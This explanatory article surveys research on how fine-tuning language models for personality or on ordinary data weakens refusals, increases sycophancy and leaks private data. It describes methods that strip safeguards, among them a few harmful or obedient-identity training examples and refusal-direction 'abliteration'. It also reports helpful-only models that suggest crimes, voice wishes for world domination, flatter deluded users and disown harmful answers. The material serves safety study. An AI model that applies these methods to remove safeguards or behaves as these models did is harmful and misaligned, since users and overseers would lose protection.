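# How retuning a language model for personality can weaken its safety

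## What it means to retune a model for personality

A large language model is a neural network that writes by predicting text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions, decline to help with certain harmful things and talk in a recognisable way. Developers now retune models for personality by taking one that already behaves acceptably and training it again to be friendlier, funnier or more like a particular character. The same weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) produce both a model's tone and its refusals, so training aimed at one can also change the other.

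### From text predictor to aligned model

The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to continue documents of every kind, from news articles to forum threads. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* likens the result to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the correct answer, George W. Bush, but then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the day of the week on which 2009 began.

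Developers then put the model through post-training, for which Lambert lists three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example replies, which teaches it to answer a question and then stop. Preference training moves it towards replies preferred by people, or by a scoring model used in their place. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and reinforces the attempts that succeed. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse requests. Developers can include refusals among the example replies, and during preference training they can mark a refusal as the better answer to a dangerous request. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, so the same method shapes both how a model talks and which requests it refuses.

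A model is called aligned if, after training, it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An aligned model can still be wrong, flattering, or easy to trick. Retuning means training an aligned model further to change how it behaves, in this case its personality.

A model's persona is the consistent manner or character it presents. According to Anthropic, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting human writing requires it, and post-training then refines one of them, the "Assistant" who answers the user. Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure how much of their behaviour it explains. If this account is roughly right, retuning a model for personality edits a character who already has other traits, and those traits may change too.

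### Ways of giving a model a personality

The easiest way to change a model's personality is with a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the conversation, such as an instruction to be warm and informal. This involves no training, so the model's weights stay the same, and deleting the text restores the old behaviour.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer collects conversations, has the replies written or rewritten in the desired manner, and trains the model to assign those replies a higher probability. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content, and most personality data is of this kind. Harmful fine-tuning uses data that teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, whether or not the developer intended it.

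Adjusting every weight in a large model is expensive, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, r (the rank) is the width of B, and α sets how strongly the addition counts. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used rank 8 on four models with downloadable weights, and two graphics processors were enough for all but the largest. The saving is in what the developer has to train. The product BA is as large as W and can shift every entry in it,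 so a cheap LoRA run may still change a model's behaviour a good deal.

Preference training needs pairs of replies, one better and one worse. In the older form, the developer trains a reward model to predict which reply people would choose, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For a prompt x with preferred reply y⁺ and rejected reply y⁻, it minimises

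−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. Training makes the good reply more likely, relative to the bad one, than it was under the original model.

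Developers often add a KL penalty, a term that grows as the retuned model's output probabilities move away from the original's. This helps preserve safety somewhat, but the penalty applies to the prompts in the training data. If those are all friendly small talk, it does little to directly limit changes in how the model responds to dangerous requests.

The remaining method, activation steering, changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A developer runs the model on warm replies and on neutral ones, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the neutral average from the warm one. The difference is a vector that roughly represents warmth. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations as the model generates text makes the output warmer, and subtracting it makes the output colder. Like a system prompt, activation steering doesn't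 change the model's weights.

Real pipelines combine these methods. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of what the large companies call character training. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving, sycophantic and malicious ones. A larger "teacher" model received the statements in its system prompt and answered a set of questions in character. The model being retuned answered the same questions without that prompt. The researchers then trained it with DPO, using the teacher's answers as preferred and the model's own as rejected, with a KL penalty for stability. Next, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those. Both training stages used rank-64 LoRA.

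The trained personas withstood adversarial prompts better than those produced by system prompts or activation steering. Developers want that robustness, but it also makes any other changes from the training matter more, because they too are in the weights and carry into every conversation.

### Manner and identity

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish persona training from role-play. Persona training changes how a model communicates, such as its warmth, formality or directness, but the model remains an AI assistant. In role-play, the model takes on the identity of a specific real or fictional person, or an explicit role such as tutor or therapist. Role-play training builds that identity into the model's weights, typically with a name and a history.

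Some retuning clearly changes only a model's manner and some clearly changes more, but the cases in between are hard to classify. When Maiya and colleagues asked a Llama model trained to be nonchalant to write a biography of itself, it kept its name but said that "Llama" was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Their malicious persona is still nominally an assistant, but it gives advice meant to do damage, which is clearly more than a change of manner.

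The same researchers asked several versions of a smaller Llama model where to buy steroids. The original replied "I can't help with that." The caring version offered "to gently suggest exploring healthier approaches". The sarcastic version said "you must be planning on becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger or something" and pointed to legal supplements. Maiya and colleagues count all of these as refusals. Developers hope personality training will work this way, changing the model's voice without changing its decision. A model trained as a named character, such as a gruff ship's doctor, might refuse in the character's voice, or it might name a supplier because the character would.

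### The properties that can fall

"Safety" covers several things here, and a model can lose one while keeping the rest.

The most familiar safety behavior is refusing harmful requests when the user asks plainly. Testers measure it with the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. Another is resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a story. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts that get a reply judged unsafe. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still give no useful answer.

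Correcting a user's false belief involves no harmful request. The corresponding failure is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that it is a sphere, while the warmer one offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat. When a user is vulnerable because they are distressed, isolated or losing touch with reality, a good reply may need to comfort them, decline to endorse a bad plan and point them towards other help, all in a few sentences. No single percentage can measure how well a reply does this, and a flat refusal may be among the worse answers.

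In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, warmth training led models to make more factual errors but left their refusal rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, about the same. A developer who checked only refusals would have missed the increase in errors.

A safety regression occurs when a new version of a model does worse on one of these properties than the version it was made from, as measured by the same test. The test must be the same because different prompts or a stricter judge can lower the score even if the model hasn't changed.

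How large a regression looks depends on how it is reported. Suppose a test has 500 harmful requests, and the original model refuses 490 of them (98%) while the retuned one refuses 470 (94%). The refusal rate has fallen by 4 percentage points, or about 4% relative to the original 98%. The share of requests the model doesn't refuse has also changed by 4 percentage points, from 2% to 6%, but that is a relative increase of 200%, from 10 requests to 30. All of these figures are correct, but someone promoting the model would choose different ones from someone criticizing it.

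Published results have the same ambiguity. Ibrahim and colleagues report that warmth training made wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more likely on average, and that errors rose by 60.3% in relative terms, averaged across tasks. The relative increase is much larger because the original models made few mistakes, and very few on some tasks.

Totals can also hide changes on individual test items. A negative flip is an item that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. In the invented test above, the retuned model might refuse all ten requests that the original had answered, but answer 30 others that the original had refused. The total number of refusals would fall by 20, even though there were 30 negative flips.

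### Why developers do it anyway

Anthropic and OpenAI have given different reasons for training models for character. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) presents character training as part of alignment. It argues that traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness determine how a model reacts to new and difficult situations, and that good traits might even make it more discerning about what to refuse. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of traits, then had Claude generate user messages relevant to each trait, answer them in several ways, and rank its own answers. They trained a preference model on the rankings. One trait expresses a wish for a "warm relationship" with users but adds that they should not take the relationship for more than it is. Anthropic also warned that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a bad trait in a model.

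OpenAI's case rests more on what users want. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a model "warmer by default" because AI should be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart, and offered preset styles from Professional to Cynical. Users had "openly rebelled" at earlier changes to ChatGPT's personality, Axios reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, argued that one manner could not suit more than 800 million people. But she conceded in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that personalisation goes wrong if it only tells users what they want to hear, and that a few people may grow attached to a model at the expense of their real lives. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users.

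OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that tone and style are defaults that may change as a conversation develops. Only an explicit instruction can override the defaults for truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Users and developers cannot override the hard safety rules. OpenAI admits in the same piece that its models do not fully match the Spec, that training can teach behaviour the Spec forbids, and that personality and safety boundaries often need different techniques and fail in different ways.

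Not everyone agrees with OpenAI about what counts as style. An earlier version of its Spec described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that it also dropped most of the style rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected that some of what OpenAI removed or shortened had never been style, and argued that kindness and love of humanity are not "mere stylistic preferences".

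The disagreement is over whether a model's manner can be separated from its substance, and experiments can test this. If it can, a developer should be able to make a model warmer, or make it talk like a pirate, without changing its refusals, its resistance to jailbreaks, its honesty or its handling of people in trouble. If it can't, changing the personality will always change at least one of these, and the developer needs to know which ones and by how much.

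## How much fine-tuning it takes to weaken refusals

Most of the evidence that retuning can damage safety comes from experiments unrelated to personality. Researchers fine-tuned an aligned model on ordinary data, such as general instructions or customer messages, and sent the original and fine-tuned versions the same harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions often refused fewer of them, in some cases after only 100 training examples. The effect varied enormously, from models that answered most of the harmful requests to models that refused slightly more of them than before.

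### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5, so it excludes replies that were only partly harmful.

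The first experiments fine-tuned models on 10, 50 or 100 openly harmful examples, each pairing a dangerous request with an answer that complied. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and undid most of its refusals. For Llama, five epochs (passes through the training data) on ten examples updated the weights only five times.

Next the researchers wrote ten conversations that gave the model a new name and an identity built around obedience. In some of them the model restated who it was. In others it carried out a harmless request, always with the same eager opening. The researchers designed this as an attack, but it was also a persona change. The original models had a harmfulness rate of 0% under a system prompt describing the identity. After training on the conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate under the same prompt rose to 7.3% at three epochs, 49.1% at five and 87.3%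 at ten. The researchers kept the prompt in place and used the model's new name throughout the tests, so these figures don't measure how it would behave out of character.

Finally, they trained both models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Dolly has nearly 15,000 examples and Alpaca has more.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: harmfulness rate before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat: before → after |
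|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedient-identity examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions did much less damage than fine-tuning on the other data, but it still made GPT-3.5 Turbo's worst replies almost six times as common. Both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others.

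### Harmful and benign data in practice

Harmful training data can be hard to identify by reading it. The ten obedient-identity conversations contained nothing toxic, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. They still count as harmful fine-tuning because they taught the model to comply with whatever users asked. Moderation can also miss openly harmful data. OpenAI's tool flagged only 17 of 100 harmful requests and 21 of the 100 answers to them, although the GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples its worst score.

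OpenAI found that training a model to answer incorrectly in one narrow subject made it misbehave on unrelated, open-ended questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training the model on correct answers did not have this effect. A filter that looks for dangerous topics would be unlikely to catch wrong answers about a harmless subject.

Personality data could fall on either side of this line. Replies that a writer has only made friendlier are benign, but a set in which a cheerful character never refuses a request looks more like the ten conversations of Qi and colleagues. The writer may not notice the resemblance, because none of the requests in the set are harmful.

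### Ordinary data and newer models

Small models are often fine-tuned for customer support, using mundane data. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support, then tested them with SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The models' average share of strong refusals dropped from 42.6% to single digits.

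Choudhari and Singh prepared the messages in three ways: with personal information removed, with it left in, and with it left in but the two speakers' roles swapped. Refusals weakened most when the personal information was left in. Those models also included personal details in their harmful replies at double-digit rates, and they leaked identifiers when asked philosophical questions unrelated to bookings. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals. Removing personal information therefore looks worthwhile, but it doesn't make this kind of fine-tuning safe. The models did not refuse firmly even before fine-tuning, which may have made them easier to shift.

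A medical example comes closer to personality. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, that took on a helpful clinical persona after training on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its accuracy on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%. Its refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and by about half as many points on AdvBench, from 96.0% to 81.5%. Ibrahim and colleagues used AdvBench, where the drop was smaller, when they found that warmth training left refusals about the same.

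*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) makes a much wider comparison, covering 138 versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all fine-tuned only on benign data. Most of the runs used LoRA on 1,600 examples, with 200 updates. Each version responded to 288 harmful requests, and a judge model labelled the responses. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, the researchers' threshold for weakened refusal.

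In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B how to rob a bank. The original model refused, and so did a version trained on maths problems. A version given the same amount of training on Alpaca instead began to list the steps. The figure of 84 out of 138 depends on which datasets the researchers chose, so it isn't the odds that a typical developer faces.

### What changes the size of the effect

Cao and colleagues found that the kind of training data mattered greatly. Across seven of their models, LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, training on Dolly did so in 18 of 21, and training on a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left compliance within a few points of the original, but compliance in OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the maths problems.

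That maths result is disputed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on the same maths problems in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Cao and colleagues found that the same model's harmful compliance fell from 0.7% to 0.3%. Heavier training in *RefusalGuard* might explain the difference, since Cao and colleagues trained briefly and adjusted only the attention part of each layer. Personality data consists mostly of open-ended replies, so its form is closer to Alpaca than to a maths exercise.

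New material in the fine-tuning data seems to weaken a model's safety more than the training itself does. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had a small Llama model answer questions from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. After five epochs it was only slightly more harmful than at the start, and far less harmful than the same model trained on the datasets' original answers. This is a problem for personality training, which aims to teach replies that the model wouldn't have written.

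Selecting the safest training examples helps only partly. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data. After training on them, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the language of the training data and the language of the test. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covers benign data in nine languages and reports that compliance with unsafe prompts rose as much as fourfold.

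How many examples it takes depends on how the developer trains. Guo and colleagues compared 100 Alpaca examples with 5,000, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. These are the attack success rates:

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
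| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Extra safety training beforehand did not keep refusals from weakening. Guo and colleagues first trained one copy of the Llama model on about 10,000 more refusals, which lowered its attack success rate to 0%. When they then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples, the rate rose to 59.6%.

The all-weights figures should be read with some caution, because that training also damaged the models in other ways. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the standard Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would score about 25%. Nobody would release that last model, so its safety hardly matters. But Cao and colleagues used a gentler setting for their 18 all-weights runs and still ended with compliance between 41% and 84%. LoRA on the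 same two models and datasets gave 23% to 59%, so it weakened refusals less but didn't prevent the problem. The damage from LoRA also came early. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 points after 200 examples and by 18 after 400, out of a final rise of 22.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate made the safety loss much larger for most tasks, but it also usually improved task accuracy. A developer who chooses settings for quality alone will therefore tend to pick the rate that weakens safety more. Qi and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on Alpaca damaged safety more with higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update).

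Findings on the number of epochs are less consistent. Qi and colleagues found that further passes through Alpaca did not necessarily make a model more harmful. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness either kept rising or stayed high for five epochs. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune models on tasks with checkable answers. Their 8-billion-parameter models became less safe early on, but after the fifth epoch they were about as safe as before training.

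Models from different developers also respond differently to the same training. Cao and colleagues gave each model the same LoRA training on Alpaca. Compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 3.1% to about 26% in Qwen3-8B, from 7.3% to between 18% and 24% in Google's Gemma-3-12B, and from 24.3% to between 64% and 68% in Mistral's Ministral-8B. Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, which had the weakest refusals at the start of their tests, lost a lot of safety even at the lower learning rate. Strong initial refusals don't guarantee that a model will stay safe either, since Llama had the lowest compliance of Cao's four models before training.

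Chance accounts for part of these differences. The three Llama runs on Alpaca differed only in the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the examples, but they ended at 34.4%, 47.2% and 59.0%. A study with only one run could have reported any of these figures.

Including refusals in the training data also limits the loss of safety. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 21.8% instead of 31.8%, and 1,000 examples did no better. Adding ten safety examples to the ten obedient-identity conversations cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. In every case the model remained less safe than the original.

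Results from medical models are harder to interpret. According to *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), unsafe replies became 59.6 percentage points more common in UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on medical text without explicit safety data. In Aloe-Beta, whose developers included safety examples, unsafe replies fell from 59.7% to 23.9%. The comparison is uneven because Aloe-Beta started from a pretrained model that had not been trained to refuse. In a second test, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was instead safer than its parent and Aloe was less safe, though that test may have used different versions of the models. Comparing these two models therefore doesn't establish whether the safety data made the difference.

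### Models trained to comply with everything

Some developers remove refusals on purpose. A helpful-only model is trained to comply with every request, however harmful. Researchers use such models to find out, for example, how much a model could help with a cyberattack if it never refused. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, by researchers from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, examined five of them. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other two were based on Alibaba's Qwen models. One was called Jinx, and the other was made by "abliteration", which edits a model's weights to remove its refusal direction (the direction in its internal activations associated with refusing).

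The five models behaved quite differently. Jinx suggested crimes to users who had asked nothing harmful, and expressed a wish for world domination. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more rarely, mostly by saying it would like fewer restrictions so that it could help people better. The abliterated Qwen model was also somewhat misaligned. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often still refused harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. When the researchers questioned Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 about harmful answers they had just given, both often disowned them. Most of the five also agreed with users who expressed delusions.

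The researchers did not know how the developers had trained these models, so they trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, using examples of compliance with harmful requests. Their models showed many of the same faults. When they instead trained on an equal amount of benign data as a control, harmful compliance stayed low. This is hard to reconcile with the results on Alpaca and Dolly. The difference may be due to the choice of benign data, which had a large effect in the experiments of Cao and colleagues.

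Refusal training also affected warmth, which is the reverse of the problem that personality training raises. In test messages, a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something else. The original models almost always offered some sympathy before answering, but many of the helpful-only models just answered the question.

However, models can lose their refusals without misbehaving broadly. The researchers wrote a description of a coherent helpful-only character and trained models on it with methods close to those of Maiya and colleagues. These models complied with harmful requests just as readily but showed much less misalignment elsewhere, although they still often agreed with deluded users.

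### Larger models and commercial services

It is unclear whether fine-tuning weakens safety less in larger models. Cao and colleagues gave three sizes of Qwen3 the same LoRA training on instruction data. Harmful compliance rose from 3% or less to an average of 27% at 8 billion parameters, 19% at 14 billion and 17% at 32 billion. But LoRA matrices of a fixed rank are a smaller fraction of a larger model, so the larger models may have done better only because the training altered them less. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test built on Japanese medical conversations, medical fine-tuning lowered the larger model's safety score more, from 6.40 to 4.85 for Qwen3-32B compared with 5.60 to 4.50 for Qwen3-8B.

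For models above 32 billion parameters, most of the evidence on refusals comes from training on harmful data. Fraser and colleagues report that Lermen and Rogers-Smith cut refusals from 100% to about 1% by training Llama 2 chat models of up to 70 billion parameters on harmful examples. They also cite Zhan and colleagues, who removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. Neither result is much evidence about what happens when a developer only wants to make a chatbot friendlier.

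Newer experiments on commercial models have looked at privacy more than refusals. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) shows that fine-tuning Google's Gemini through its public interface made it easier to extract personal data. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues fine-tuned six models, some of them closed, on benign data. The models began to share users' information where they shouldn't, while their scores on standard safety benchmarks stayed high. The data that caused this included emotional conversations and examples that rewarded helpfulness, both of which a personality dataset might well contain.

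None of these studies reports refusal rates for a current flagship model before and after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo date from 2023. Fraser and colleagues ran a smaller set of experiments on a newer commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but warn that the results are hard to compare with those for open models because users can see and control so little of the training. Cao and colleagues tested nothing above 32 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues call the behaviour of the largest models an open question. Most of the detailed evidence on benign fine-tuning and refusals therefore comes from small and medium-sized open models, which are much smaller than the systems most people use.

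## Why training on style can change refusals

Researchers have offered four main explanations for how training on tone could weaken refusals, even when the examples are as unrelated to malware or fraud as friendlier replies about gardening. Refusals may depend on the first few words of a reply, which style training tends to change. Training on harmless examples may change a model's weights in the same direction as training on harmful ones. Training on a style may make a model more willing to answer harmful requests in that style. Finally, personality and refusal may overlap inside the model, so that changing one changes the other. Experiments support each explanation, but none accounts for all the results, and few of the experiments used personality data.

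### Refusals that depend on the opening words

A language model predicts text one piece, or token, at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the first few tokens of a reply influence everything that follows.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes those first few tokens, which it calls shallow safety alignment. The aligned models tested in the paper refused in nearly fixed phrases. Given the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

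Those phrases strongly affected the rest of the reply. The pretrained version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, presumably because a reply that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Conversely, when they started the aligned version's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time.

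Suppose a model always begins its reply to a harmful request with either "I cannot" or "Great question!". Training it on cheerful replies could change how often it uses each opening without changing what it writes after each one.

| | Original model | After training on cheerful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening with "I cannot" | 98% | 40% |
| Chance of opening with "Great question!" | 2% | 60% |
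| Chance of a harmful answer after "I cannot" | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of a harmful answer after "Great question!" | 80% | 80% |
| Overall chance of a harmful answer | 2.6% | 48.4% |

The bottom row shows the overall chance of a harmful answer, which is the chance of each opening times the chance of a harmful answer after it, added together. For the original model, that is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.80, or about 2.6%. The original model was already likely to give a harmful answer after a cheerful opening, but it almost never opened that way.

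Fine-tuning also tends to change the opening of a reply more than the rest. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss on each token of an example. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a token with a probability of 2% has a loss of 3.9, while one with a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.2. In general, the lower a token's probability, the harder training pushes the model towards it.

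When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss was highest on the first few tokens of the answers, and the model's probabilities changed most there too. The model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, and to 87.9% after six.

Benign data can have a similar but weaker effect. Training the same model to summarise chat conversations raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a penalty on changes to the first five tokens of its responses, the rate rose only to 3.2%, which is good evidence that most of the increase came from changes to those tokens. In Gemma-7B, however, training on summaries barely changed the rate even without the penalty.

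Training on personality data seems likely to change how a model's replies begin, because a persona often shows in the opening. But a model can open differently and still refuse. The caring and sarcastic models trained by Maiya and colleagues both refused, each in its own voice, to help a user buy steroids. The risk of compliance is probably greater when the training data has many cheerful openings and no refusals, because the model gets no examples of declining cheerfully.

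"Shallow" describes a model's behavior better than its ability to detect harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted replies partway through, inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and examined the model's activations at that point. The further a reply had gone, the more clearly those activations separated harmful replies from harmless ones. So a model can keep writing a harmful answer even while its activations distinguish that answer from a harmless one.

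Safety training also affects how shallow the alignment is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Qi and colleagues studied models from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may depend less on their opening words.

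### Harmless examples that act like harmful ones

Some harmless data weakens refusals far more than other harmless data. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) uses gradients to investigate why. The gradient of a training example contains one number for each weight in the model, showing how the loss on that example would change if that weight changed slightly. Training uses these numbers to set the direction in which each weight moves.

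Suppose a developer takes one small training step on a harmless example z. The loss on a harmful example h then falls by approximately

η · g(z) · g(h)

where η is the learning rate, g(z) and g(h) are the two gradients, and the dot between them means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. If the total is positive, training on the harmless example also makes the harmful answer slightly more likely.

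Long gradients would dominate this comparison, so the researchers compared only their directions, using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists when treated as vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

He and colleagues removed harmful requests and refusals from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They then took ten harmful examples about illegal activities, along with safe answers to the same requests. They scored each harmless example by how much its gradient resembled those of the harmful answers, minus how much it resembled those of the safe answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples and sent it the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Before fine-tuning, the model had an attack success rate of 0%.

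| 100 training examples | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, lowest gradient scores | 3.8% |
| Alpaca, chosen at random | 13.0% |
| The same random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Alpaca, random requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca, random maths questions | 56.3% |
| Alpaca, highest gradient scores | 66.5% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

The highest-scoring harmless examples weakened safety as much as openly harmful ones, and they also weakened it in other models. A similar selection, made with Llama-2-7B-Chat by comparing activations instead of gradients, gave Llama-3-8B an attack success rate of 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples.

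The rewritten lists matter most for a developer who is changing a model's style. Some of the rewriting did little more than put "1." at the start of an answer, so the content hardly changed, but the attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Many of the high-scoring examples also had a recognisable format. Of the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, 45 were requests for lists. When the researchers used hate speech as the harmful reference instead, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions.

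This explanation overlaps with the one about opening words. He et al. calculated gradients from only the first ten tokens of each answer, which were the most informative. They suggest that a model trained on lists may learn to open with "1. The first step is..." instead of an apology. Lists may therefore resemble harmful answers mainly in how they begin.

Gradient similarity is a less reliable guide than the table suggests. The researchers first scored examples only by their similarity to harmful ones. Training on the lowest-scoring Alpaca examples then gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the highest-scoring ones. For Dolly, the rates were 47.9% for the lowest-scoring examples and 4.9% for the highest. The ranking worked only after the researchers included safe answers in the scoring, and they could only speculate about why.

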